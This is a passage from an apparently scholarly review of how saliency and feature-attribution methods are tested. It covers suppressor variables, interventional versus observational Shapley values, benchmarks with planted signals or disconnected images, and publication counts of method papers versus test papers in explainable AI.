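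The useless channel can even receive the larger weight. In another of their examples, channel 1 had a correlation of 0.83 with the class and channel 2 a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination reached 0.92, and it gave channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Removing the noise required that weight, so it was not a sign of a badly trained model.

Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, up to a constant factor:

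aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the sensor example, the output equals s, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂. If +1 and −1 are equally common, the result is (1, 0), which is the correct answer to the data question.

They checked this remedy on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels. The signal made up 10 per cent of the measurements and a distractor 60 per cent. The classifiers' weights correlated with the signal's true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the type of classifier, while the converted weights reached 0.96 to 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the class label, which requires no classifier, did equally well.

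Simonyan and colleagues posted the gradient map a few weeks later. They wanted to rank pixels by their influence on the class score, which is the model question. They started from what looks like the opposite premise, that the size of a linear weight "defines the importance" of its pixel, and for that purpose the premise is sound. They switched to the data question when they expected the highest-ranked pixels to lie on the object. But a network might use a patch of sky to judge the light and correct the object's colours, and a correct map of that network would mark the sky.

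### Benchmarks that penalise suppressors

The brain-imaging simulation later became a benchmark for saliency methods. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, first circulated in November 2021, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) proposed that a feature may count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. The images were 8 by 8 pixels, with the signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. Under their definition, any importance assigned to the right half was therefore an error. The linear classifiers they trained were almost perfectly accurate at the strongest signal.

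Wilming and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked related pixels above unrelated ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Four methods came close to 1, including the covariance remedy and PatternNet, Kindermans and colleagues' extension of it to neural networks. Because a model may use only some of the related pixels, Wilming and colleagues also tried a measure that gives little weight to omissions, and the methods ranked in a similar order.

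Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the simulation with algebra. They used two features whose noise has a correlation of c and standard deviations of s₁ and s₂. Only x₁ contains the signal. The best linear model has the weights

w₁ = α, w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂

where α scales the weights to a length of 1. With c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, values that they use for illustration, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the feature with the signal.

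Wilming and colleagues then derived each method's output for this model. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise is correlated. Counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision, do too. The covariance remedy and several other methods that use the correlations in the training data give it a score of zero.

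Deletion tests also reward methods for marking the suppressor, as they did with Hooker and colleagues' noise features. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that this makes such methods look faithful. This is a fault only if the method is meant to explain the data. A test of faithfulness to the model should reward a method for marking a feature the model needs.

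### The case for crediting the suppressor

Likewise, a method meant to explain the model should credit the suppressor, so these results count against it only if importance means a relationship with the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) assumes that meaning in its title. But if sensor 2 fails and reads zero, the model outputs s + d and its predictions go wrong. An engineer who had seen the scores (1, 0) would have had no warning that the model depended on sensor 2.

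A method can also get a perfect score on the benchmark without explaining the model. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that, in their linear setting, the covariance between each pixel and the label is enough for the best possible result. A map of these covariances would be the same for a trained network and one with random weights, so it would fail the randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues. PatternNet does use the model, but its map for a single image barely resembled that image and closely matched the average map for the whole dataset. A high score on this benchmark is evidence that a method finds features related to the label, but it is little evidence that the method can explain one prediction by one model.

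Wilming and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with tasks such as debugging. But they argue that nobody can understand that influence without knowing how the features vary together, since x₁ and x₂ are correlated in real data. They also argue that people assume a highlighted feature is related to the target. In one of their examples, a disease is equally common in men and women, but a marker for it has a different normal level in each. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker, and a doctor who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk. This danger comes from how people read the map, though, and a label explaining which question the map answers might reduce it.

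In 2026, Haufe and colleagues raised the harder problem of what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the person's heart beats more strongly, both sensor readings rise equally and x₁ − x₂ stays the same. x₂ affects the output only when it changes alone, as when the sensor breaks. The model therefore uses x₂ in the sense that editing it changes the output, but the output is unrelated to x₂ across real cases.

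The difference matters when the feature is a protected attribute such as race or sex. Suppose a hiring test favours one group, and a model subtracts the advantage. An attribution method will highlight the protected attribute, and a regulator may take this as proof of discrimination when the model is correcting for the test's bias. A score of zero would not help either, because it would hide the model's use of the attribute. The regulator needs to know both that the model uses the attribute and why, which a single importance score can't show.

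Haufe and colleagues want every method to begin with a formal statement of the problem it solves, and they accept that different users may need different notions of a correct explanation. But they maintain that methods that credit suppressors can't reliably serve their main purposes: diagnosing models and data, making scientific discoveries and finding what to change in the world. The argument is convincing for the last two purposes but weaker for diagnosis, because a developer checking whether a model depends on a fragile sensor needs the method to credit that sensor even if it is a suppressor.

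Their proposed requirement is also flawed, because it considers features one at a time. In the parity task of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, no single bit is related to the class, so the requirement would forbid a method from marking any bit as important. Wilming and colleagues had recognised a similar difficulty with photographs, where objects of different classes can occupy the same place and only combinations of pixels distinguish them.

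Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that measuring importance one feature at a time is not enough. Their example is a product of two features that are each 0 or 1. It doesn't quite work, because learning that one feature is 1 raises the chance that the product is 1 from a quarter to a half. If the values are −1 and +1 instead, neither feature alone helps predict the product, but the two together determine it.

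Looking at features together brings suppressors back, as their example of a blood test shows. The patient has eaten breakfast, and the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, in grams, and Y is 1 for the 15 per cent of patients who have diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 135, the formula implies a 66 per cent chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 0.3 per cent after 100 grams, because the larger breakfast already accounts for the reading. Shapley values therefore show carbohydrate as lowering the risk, although nobody would recommend a large breakfast to prevent diabetes. Martin and Haufe remove the effect by calculating as if an experimenter had set the glucose level. This requires a diagram of what causes what, which the data alone generally can't supply.

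### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers who work with Shapley values had already argued over the same choice. The Shapley method adds features one at a time, so it needs a rule for filling in the features it has not yet added. The interventional rule fills them in without regard to the features already added, while the observational rule uses values that tend to occur with those features.

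The sensor example shows the difference. Suppose that the heartbeat d follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and that the readings are again 4 and 3. The interventional rule gives (4, −3), the same as gradient times input. Under the observational rule, knowing only x₂ leaves the expected output at 0, and adding x₁ raises it to 1. Knowing only x₁ = 4 puts the expected output at 0.42, because a high reading makes s = 1 more likely, and adding x₂ raises it by another 0.58. The averages are

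x₁: (1 + 0.42)/2 = 0.71, x₂: (0 + 0.58)/2 = 0.29

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes interventional values as true to the model and observational values as true to the data, and argues that the right choice depends on the application. But x₂ still receives an observational value of 0.29, so "true to the data" does not mean that unrelated features score zero. Wilming and colleagues likewise found algebraically that both rules credited the suppressor.

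Chen and colleagues supported each choice with an experiment. For the model question, they trained a model on LendingClub data to predict whether borrowers would default, then let each applicant reset up to ten features to the average, in the order of their Shapley values. The interventional order lowered the predicted risk far more. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the score changes when that feature is reset.

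For the data question, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to genes the Lasso had left out. Interventional values did about as well when the model was an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours. A scientist with a data question may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution method.

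Observational values can also assign importance to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational values still gave some importance to body mass index, which was not an input but is correlated with those features. This is wrong as a description of the model, but it could help an auditor find out whether the model relies on features correlated with a sensitive one that the developers left out.

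Chen and colleagues concluded that explanations true to the model are best for most uses of explainable AI. This is the clearest support for crediting suppressors, and it fits saliency maps, which people use to learn what a network relied on. Researchers still disagree, however. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional rule for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational rule for risk management, because the interventional rule tests the model on combinations of features that never occur.

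### Maps that answer neither question

Crediting a suppressor is defensible only if the score reflects what the model does, and an experiment with photographs casts doubt on whether it does. *Feature salience* used 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark covered part of 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In another, the watermark appeared on half the pictures of each animal, and a third version had no watermarks. Networks trained on the uneven version relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it was equally common for cats and dogs.

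The experimenters then measured how much importance five methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, assigned to the watermarked area. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation, while the version of the data used to train the network explained at most 3 per cent. The maps therefore looked much the same for networks that had learned to rely on the watermark and networks that had trained without it.

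A saliency map that gives the watermark some importance may be correct even for a network trained without watermarks. The AUROC of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had watermarks, so the watermark did affect their output. But a map that was true to the model or to the training data should have separated the versions much more clearly. The methods' maps also resembled the output of an edge detector.

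### Boxes as a borrowed answer

The box in a localisation score is a fact about the data, but anyone who doesn't separate the two questions can easily mistake it for an answer about the model as well. With thousands of boxes already drawn on photographs and a public competition in place, a test with a known answer then seems to exist. There seems to be little reason to build a network whose features are known.

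The papers support parts of this account. Simonyan and colleagues moved from the model question to the data question without giving an argument, and both they and Selvaraju and colleagues reported localisation scores. The distinction between explaining the data and explaining the model was in print by 2008, and a warning about linear weights appeared just before the gradient map. It is an inference that bounding boxes discouraged anyone from running a better test, because no researcher in these papers gives a localisation score as the reason for not using a known answer.

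The inventors of the methods did not all confuse explaining the data with explaining the model. Simonyan and colleagues presented localisation as a use for their maps, not as proof that the maps were correct. Smilkov and colleagues believed there was no ground truth, so they did not think bounding boxes supplied it. Samek and colleagues did not require a heatmap to cover the object, and Ribeiro and colleagues used text to test directly whether explanations reflected the model. The confusion may have mattered more to people who chose a method by its published localisation score, but these papers don't record how users chose.

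The confusion also affected the tests that did arrive. Kindermans and colleagues applied the example of Haufe and colleagues to saliency methods, but they used its answer about the data to judge methods that people wanted for explaining the model. Their paper came three and a half years after the example. Distance doesn't explain the delay, since Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the paper's co-authors, worked at the same Berlin university as Haufe.

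A test can tell the two kinds of map apart only if it includes features for which the two questions have different answers. One way to create such a feature is to train a network to ignore an object that is visible in the photograph.

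## Building cases with a known answer for image models

### Objects that one network needs and another ignores

Yang and Been Kim cut objects out of MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and pasted them at random positions in photographs of scenes. They used ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The dataset had 1,000 images of each combination, or 100,000 in total. They trained one ResNet-50 network to name the object and another to name the scene. A pasted dog is essential for naming the object but doesn't help with naming the scene, because dogs are equally common in every scene.

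Yang checked which part of the image each network relied on before testing any saliency maps. The object network classified 91.1 per cent of the combined images correctly, and 93.1 per cent when grey replaced the scene. Without the object, it scored only 9.7 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The scene network scored 94.0 per cent on the combined images, 95.5 per cent without the objects and 9.8 per cent with objects on grey.

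The main score is the average importance of the object's pixels for the object network minus their average importance for the scene network. If a dog's pixels average 0.6 in the object network's map and 0.2 in the scene network's, the score is 0.4. An edge detector produces the same map for both networks, so it scores 0. A higher score is better, but no specific score counts as perfect, because Yang knew only that the object mattered more to the object network than to the scene network.

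Grad-CAM scored highest among the saliency methods, followed by SmoothGrad. TCAV, which measures how much a concept such as "dog" influences a network across many images, scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM. Kim had led the team that invented TCAV, so this was another benchmark where the top method came from someone who had helped build the benchmark.

A finer test used ten more networks trained to classify scenes. The first network's training set had a dog in every picture of one scene class, the second's had dogs in two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests helps identify them, but it becomes less useful as dogs appear in more classes, and useless when they appear in all of them. Grad-CAM gave the dog less importance as it became less useful, but guided backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges for every network. The ten networks effectively tested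 only two levels of importance, though, because removing the dog from bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in six classes or fewer, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in more.

Yang's other two scores need only one network each. The first is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object less importance than the scenery it covers. Random regions score about 50 per cent, and a perfect method should come close to 100. For the second, Yang adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's output, then checked whether the importance of that area changed by less than 10 per cent. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both. Most of the other methods gave the area much more importance when the dog was added, in over 80 per cent of images. But the gradient had done poorly on the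 contrast between networks, so its rank depended on which score was used.

Zhou and colleagues raised two objections to this design. A network may fail on a dog against plain grey because it wasn't trained on such pictures, so the failure doesn't prove that it ignores dogs. This is a fair criticism of the grey images, but removing a pasted dog leaves an ordinary photograph, and the scene network's accuracy on such photographs is good evidence that it doesn't need the objects. They also objected that a dog-shaped hole still reveals a dog. A network that recognises the outline could be using pixels just outside the object, and a correct map would then mark those pixels.

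Zhou and colleagues found a more serious fault in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and others that always showed dogs on one background and birds on another. Because a network could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the benchmark treated the background as the only place a saliency map should mark as important. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so accuracy doesn't show which of the two a network uses.

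### Labels that only the planted signal predicts

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by assigning the labels at random before planting the signal, so that the signal was the only clue to the label. They collected new photographs of birds from Flickr and paired species that a network easily confuses. Then they altered the photographs of one class in one of five ways: blurring the margins, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or printing a watermark that read "IMG" and four digits.

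The experiment used 100 ResNet-34 networks, each trained on one pair of species and one alteration. The evaluation included only the 70 per cent of networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. On the 200 test images, a network that had not learned to detect the alteration would exceed 95 per cent by chance less than once in 10⁴³ attempts.

A perfect method would put nearly all its importance inside the altered area, whatever the area's size. A random map would put 40 per cent of its importance there if the area covered 40 per cent of the image. At that size, SHAP did best of the five methods, with an average of 69 per cent. A pixel inside the area received about three times as much importance as one outside, even though the outside pixels were almost useless to the network. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse, and no method came close to 100 per cent consistently.

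The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing, but a network can use either fact, so the scoring had to allow for both. If one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom, a network could look only at the top edge and answer "second class" whenever it is empty. A correct map would then mark the empty top edge even when the picture's watermark is at the bottom. Yang's benchmark and the one from 2020 could count that as an error, whereas Zhou and colleagues accepted importance in either place.

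SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but people most need help with the faint artefacts they would otherwise miss. Only SHAP consistently gave the altered area more importance as a network learned to rely on that area during training, and only for watermarks.

Zhou and colleagues also tested cases where the bird itself remains useful. Suppose they keep 80 per cent of the original labels and the network is always right. Its accuracy would be 50 per cent with no information, at most 80 with the bird alone, and 100 with the watermark alone. Adding the watermark first therefore gains 50 points, while adding it after the bird gains at least 20. The Shapley method averages these two gains, so it credits the watermark with at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70 per cent. In general, the watermark's share is at least 1.5 − r, where r is the fraction of labels kept. SHAP is meant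 to approximate Shapley values, but it followed this pattern only for watermarks and not for the other alterations.

### Rules that combine several objects

A network may also rely on several parts of an image together. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* tested this case with 64-by-64-pixel images that had a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Seven rules set the labels. Under one simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, the large box determines the label if the small box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise.

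The experimenters could generate as many images as they liked, so they tested each network on new images of every combination of objects that its rule covered. Some of these combinations differ by just one object. If adding a box changes the network's answer but adding a letter never does, the network is using the box.

The score is the share of importance that falls on the objects the rule uses. A perfect method scores 100 per cent, and the experimenters accepted any score over 50. Suppose the answer is 1 only when both boxes are present. If a map gives the large box 30 per cent of the importance, the small box 15, the letter 35 and the background 20, it scores 45 per cent and fails.

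Most of the ten methods passed on average under the two simple rules. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to pass for every combination of objects under both. The gradient, SmoothGrad, the DeConvNet and guided backpropagation did badly. Scores fell as more objects appeared in the image, even though the rule stayed the same.

On the complex rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely passed on average, and Grad-CAM dropped further. No method passed for every combination, except a version of LRP on the rule that needs both boxes. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so you could not tell from its maps which rule a network had learned.

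The black background probably favoured some methods. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and the basic forms of LRP and DeepLIFT all give black pixels no importance if black is coded as 0, whatever the network does. The four methods that did badly on the simple rules don't have this advantage, so some of the gap may come from how the images were coded. When the experimenters put the same objects on photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below 50 per cent, even on the simple rules.

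### Photographs that cannot reach the output

Rao and colleagues used two networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet-18. They arranged photographs in grids of four and connected only one photograph in each grid to the score being explained. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, and made 2,000 maps with each method. A perfect method puts all its positive importance on the connected photograph and scores 1, while a uniform map scores ¼.

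Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test almost perfectly. They could hardly fail, because the derivative of the model's score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, and none of these methods makes it nonzero. Guided backpropagation therefore passed even though it reveals very little about the class it is supposed to explain.

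Grad-CAM failed in a revealing way, by marking the disconnected photograph of the same class. The reason is that it averages the derivatives over the whole grid before multiplying. Suppose that a feature map responds to dogs with a strength of 5 in two photographs, and that only the left one is connected. The derivatives are 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so their average is ½. Grad-CAM multiplies both responses by that average:

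(5 × ½, 5 × ½) = (2.5, 2.5)

Half of the importance is on a photograph that had no influence. Layer-CAM, a later variant, avoided this error by multiplying each response by its own derivative, which gives (5, 0). RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records how the output changes, did poorly because it also credits pixels that often share a mask with an important pixel.

Rao and colleagues also questioned Grad-CAM's advantage in other comparisons. Grad-CAM usually explains only the step from the last convolutional layer to the output, while gradient methods explain the whole network. In a version of the grid with all four photographs connected, Grad-CAM looked much better than Integrated Gradients when each was applied in its usual place. When they applied both to the last convolutional layer, the gap nearly vanished.

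*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the work to seven networks and added LRP. LRP could outperform every other method when all four photographs were connected, but its results depended heavily on its propagation rules. LRP can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so one can rewrite a network to make LRP assign importance to a disconnected photograph.

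The four designs favoured different methods:

| Benchmark | Perfect score | Uniform map | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, contrast between networks | no fixed value | 0 | Grad-CAM | guided backpropagation |
| Zhou and colleagues | 100% | altered area's share of the image | SHAP (69% on average) | no method consistently near 100% |
| *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, simple rules | 100% | relevant objects' share of the image | DeepLIFT, LRP, Integrated Gradients | gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet, guided backpropagation |
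| Rao and colleagues, disconnected grid | 1 | ¼ | gradient methods, guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM, RISE |

Benchmarks with known answers did not settle which saliency method is best, because each benchmark catches a particular kind of error. For example, Grad-CAM can distinguish a network that uses the dog in an image from one that doesn't, but it can also assign importance to a second dog that the network never used.

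### When the network ignores part of the planted signal

A trained network may reach full accuracy without using every feature the experimenter planted. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed this with two training images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round shape in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Zhang and colleagues intended both shapes in each image to be the known answer, and the trained network classified both images correctly.

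They then separated the shapes into new images. The network was right every time when given only the edge shapes, but only half the time when given only the centre shapes, which is no better than guessing. It had learned to ignore the centre, so a correct map would leave the centre dark. A benchmark that counted both shapes as important would give that map a lower score.

The example is extreme, because a network needs only one difference to tell two images apart. Larger datasets have the same problem whenever part of a signal is enough to classify an image. For instance, a network can recognise a square from its corners without using its sides.

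This problem affects the four benchmarks to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues required only that the importance fall somewhere inside the altered area, so their score still works if a network uses the letters of a watermark and ignores the digits. The main score in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* is similarly tolerant, but the paper also reports how well the brightest pixels overlap with the whole object, which would penalise a correct map of a network that uses only corners. Rao and colleagues avoid the problem completely because they specify only what the network cannot use. However, tolerant scores don't distinguish a map that marks the right part of a watermark from one that marks the wrong part.

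The remedy in *AttributionLab* is to design the network as well as the data. Zhang and colleagues set all the weights by hand in a network with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard network. Its task is to say which colour covers the most pixels. The basic part checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For x = 5 and i = 4 this gives ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, and for x = 4 it gives 0. Subtracting two such checks produces a unit that responds only to the number N:

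E_N(x) = ReLU(G_{N−1}(x) − G_N(x))

A colour has a red, a green and a blue value, so the detector for a particular orange, (255, 127, 0), combines three of these units:

ReLU(E₂₅₅(red) + E₁₂₇(green) + E₀(blue) − 2)

The orange gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If the blue value were 9, the result would be 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0. Later layers count the pixels of each colour. Every coloured pixel counts equally, so a correct map must mark all of them. Nobody has to guess what training produced.

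Zhang and colleagues gave each map a score that combines the share of its importance that falls on the right pixels with the share of the right area that it covers. A perfect map scores 1, and they set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed with the usual black baseline, (0, 0, 0), although the two colours look nearly the same. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed when only pixels that supported the answer counted.

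The hand-built network also let researchers check deletion tests against a known answer. Zhang and colleagues compared a deletion test's ranking of methods with the ranking from the known answer, with and without extra units that react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The correlation was 0.61 without the extra units and 0.47 with them. For the reverse procedure, which inserts the important pixels step by step, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02. This supports the old complaint that such tests fail to separate importance from unfamiliarity.

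Zhang and colleagues admit that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. For example, the slope of its colour detectors flips from +1 to −1 when the red value in the formula passes 255, so the derivative is undefined at every correctly coloured pixel. Trained networks are unlikely to behave like this at every important pixel, so a gradient method could fail here and still work on an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the test as a check that can expose a bad method, not as proof that a method is good.

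### What the newest benchmarks change

*XAI-Units* (2025) turns this remedy into a general requirement, arguing that known answers from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the model is handcrafted too. Some earlier benchmarks for tabular data derive the correct explanation from how they generated the data. That explanation is right for the best possible model but may not be right for the imperfect one that training produces. But the requirement is stricter than necessary. Random relabelling guarantees where a trained network's information comes from, and disconnecting a photograph guarantees that it has no influence, so neither needs handcrafted weights.

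Newer work has not consistently adopted either safeguard. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, from May 2026, places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. These backgrounds are much harder than plain black and don't predict the class, so a saliency method that marks them as important is probably wrong. But the paper treats the whole shape as the correct answer and says it is reasonable to assume that the network uses the whole shape. That assumption failed in *AttributionLab*.

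The planted features may also be too easy to see. *Feature salience* calls for benchmarks in which the informative feature matches the statistics of the surrounding image and blends into it, and gives artificial lesions added to medical scans as one example of the problem. White boxes on black have the same weakness. So do pasted objects, although Yang's comparison of two networks cancels out any bias a method has toward conspicuous objects.

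Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who proposed their own framework in 2026, also describe an earlier image benchmark based on quantities that a program can measure, such as the area of a region or how often a pattern occurs. The experimenter chooses a function of these quantities, so the importance of each region follows from the function's definition rather than from a guess about what a network learned in training. In this respect, the benchmark is closer to the hand-built network than to the images with a pasted dog. It is also unrealistic, because networks trained on photographs don't compute such simple functions.

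### Could researchers have run these tests in 2014?

Almost everything the tests need was available by the end of 2014:

| Ingredient | Available | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | before deep networks | Zhou and colleagues |
| Simple drawn shapes | before deep networks | *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* |
| AlexNet, and the means to train and retrain such networks | 2012 | *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* |
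| MSCOCO's outlined objects, for pasting | May 2014 | Yang |
| The VGG networks | September 2014 | Rao and colleagues |
| ResNet | 2015 | Yang; Zhou and colleagues |

ResNet is the only item that came too late, and none of the designs depends on it. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* provides the best evidence, since it repeated its experiments on AlexNet and VGG16 and found similar results. Simonyan and Zisserman, two of the three inventors of the gradient map, also created the VGG networks. By September 2014 they had the method, the networks and the skill to train them.

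Limited computing power is a weak explanation for the delay. Rao and colleagues trained no networks. The synthetic images have 4,096 pixels each, about a twelfth as many as a 224-by-224 image. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, but on only 2,000 images each, so one pass through the data for all 100 covered fewer than a sixth as many images as one pass through ImageNet. Yang adapted trained networks on a single graphics processor, an Nvidia V100. The V100 did not exist in 2014, and older hardware would have taken longer, but a smaller experiment with fewer networks would still have been useful.

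The computation required explains the slow arrival of remove-and-retrain better than that of Yang's benchmark. Remove-and-retrain needs new networks for every method, and Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, still considered it too computationally demanding for routine use in 2026. Yang's benchmark needs only a fixed set of networks, trained once, however many methods it compares.

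The lack of shared code probably delayed the large comparisons. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* used a modified version of iNNvestigate, a library of many saliency methods published in 2019. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP from published packages. Without such tools, a researcher comparing ten methods would have had to rewrite most of them, and any poor result might have come from a programming mistake. But inventors already had working code for their own methods, and they didn't need a library to test one method on one planted signal. Shrikumar and colleagues had already compared several methods on simulated DNA in 2016 and 2017.

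The right test to run is easier to see in hindsight. A team that pasted dogs onto backgrounds in 2014 might have treated accuracy as proof of which clue the network used, the mistake that Zhou and colleagues found in the 2020 benchmark. But an imperfect test could still have caught large errors, and the grid of disconnected photographs does not carry the risk of that mistake.

There were also fewer methods to test. Only three of the image methods discussed here existed by the end of 2014: the DeConvNet, the gradient map and guided backpropagation. The disconnected grid would have revealed little about them, because a signal that travels backwards through the network can't reach a photograph that has no connection to the score. The test with white boxes on a black background would have been more informative. All three methods later scored below 50 per cent on its simplest rules. The black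 background may explain part of that result, but the scores would still have given the methods' inventors a reason to investigate. The grid would have been informative for Grad-CAM from the start. In October 2016, a trained network and four photographs were enough to show that Grad-CAM could highlight a dog the network had never used.

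## Whether publication rewards delayed the tests

Most of these tests were feasible years before anyone ran them, so perhaps researchers had little to gain from running them. The argument has three steps:

1. A new saliency method was easier to publish than a test of existing methods.
2. Researchers knew this and chose their projects accordingly.
3. So fewer tests appeared than if both kinds of work had earned the same reward.

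Acceptance rates would settle whether reviewers favored method papers over test papers of similar quality. If reviewers accepted both equally often, the argument that publication rewards delayed the tests would fail. Showing that the rewards affected what researchers worked on would require evidence that researchers change topics when rewards change, or accounts from people who dropped a test because they expected nobody to publish it. If tests became common while the rewards stayed the same, it would be doubtful that the rewards had caused the delay.

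### Counting methods and tests

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) provide the most useful count in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for paper titles containing words such as "explain" or "interpret". They found 606 papers, of which 361 were full papers about explaining machine learning models. Researchers introduced a new method in 312 of these and only applied or evaluated existing methods in the other 49. The smaller group grew substantially in 2019 and again in 2020.

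That is more than six papers on new methods for each paper of the other kind, as the first step predicts. But the count covers only published papers. Suppose researchers had submitted 1,248 method papers and 196 of the other kind. Reviewers would have accepted 25 per cent of each. If researchers had instead submitted 490 of the other kind, reviewers would have accepted only 10 per cent of those. The published numbers are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether reviewers preferred methods. A ratio of six to one also doesn't prove a shortage of tests, since a single test can cover many methods, as remove-and-retrain did.

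Inventors can also test their own methods. Of the 312 method papers, 33 per cent offered only examples as evidence, 58 per cent included some quantitative evaluation and 22 per cent included a study with people. Fewer than a quarter of the studies with people, about 16, recruited experts in the field where the method would be used.

Nauta and colleagues also list which papers used which kind of evaluation. Counting the entries for all 361 papers gives these totals, where one paper can appear in several rows:

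| What the researchers checked | Papers |
|---|---|
| Agreement with what people expect, such as hand-drawn boxes | 62 |
| Effect of removing or adding features, singly or in sequence | 40 |
| Match with a known answer in controlled synthetic data | 18 |
| Match with a white-box model | 7 |
| Change when the model's weights are randomized | 5 |

Only 25 papers compared explanations with a known answer, while 62 compared them with expectations. Of the 25, one dates from 2016 (LIME), one from 2017 (*Right for the Right Reasons*), four from 2018, seven from 2019 and twelve from 2020. The field was also growing, so this rise doesn't mean that a typical paper had become much more likely to include such a test.

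Judging by their titles, about three quarters of the 25 papers introduced a method, which complicates the argument that publication rewards delayed the tests. A preference for new methods might discourage papers that only test old ones, but it gives inventors no reason to omit a planted-signal test from a method paper, where a good result would help persuade reviewers. Inventors might omit a test that went badly, but these papers contain no evidence of that.

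The sample also represents saliency maps poorly. It includes only two of the eight methods in the earlier table of lags, LIME and Grad-CAM. The papers on the other six, like "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", are missing because their titles lack the search words or they appeared elsewhere. The totals therefore describe research on explanation in general, and the balance for image methods could have been different.

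Earlier surveys found even less testing. Nauta and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Adadi and Berrada, which found that only 5 per cent of papers evaluated their method quantitatively. Nunes and Jannach examined 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 and found some form of evaluation, other than toy examples, in 21 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 58 per cent, because the reviewers chose different papers and counted different things. Within their own sample, though, Nauta and colleagues found a slight rise in quantitative evaluation and a fall in the share of papers that relied on examples alone.

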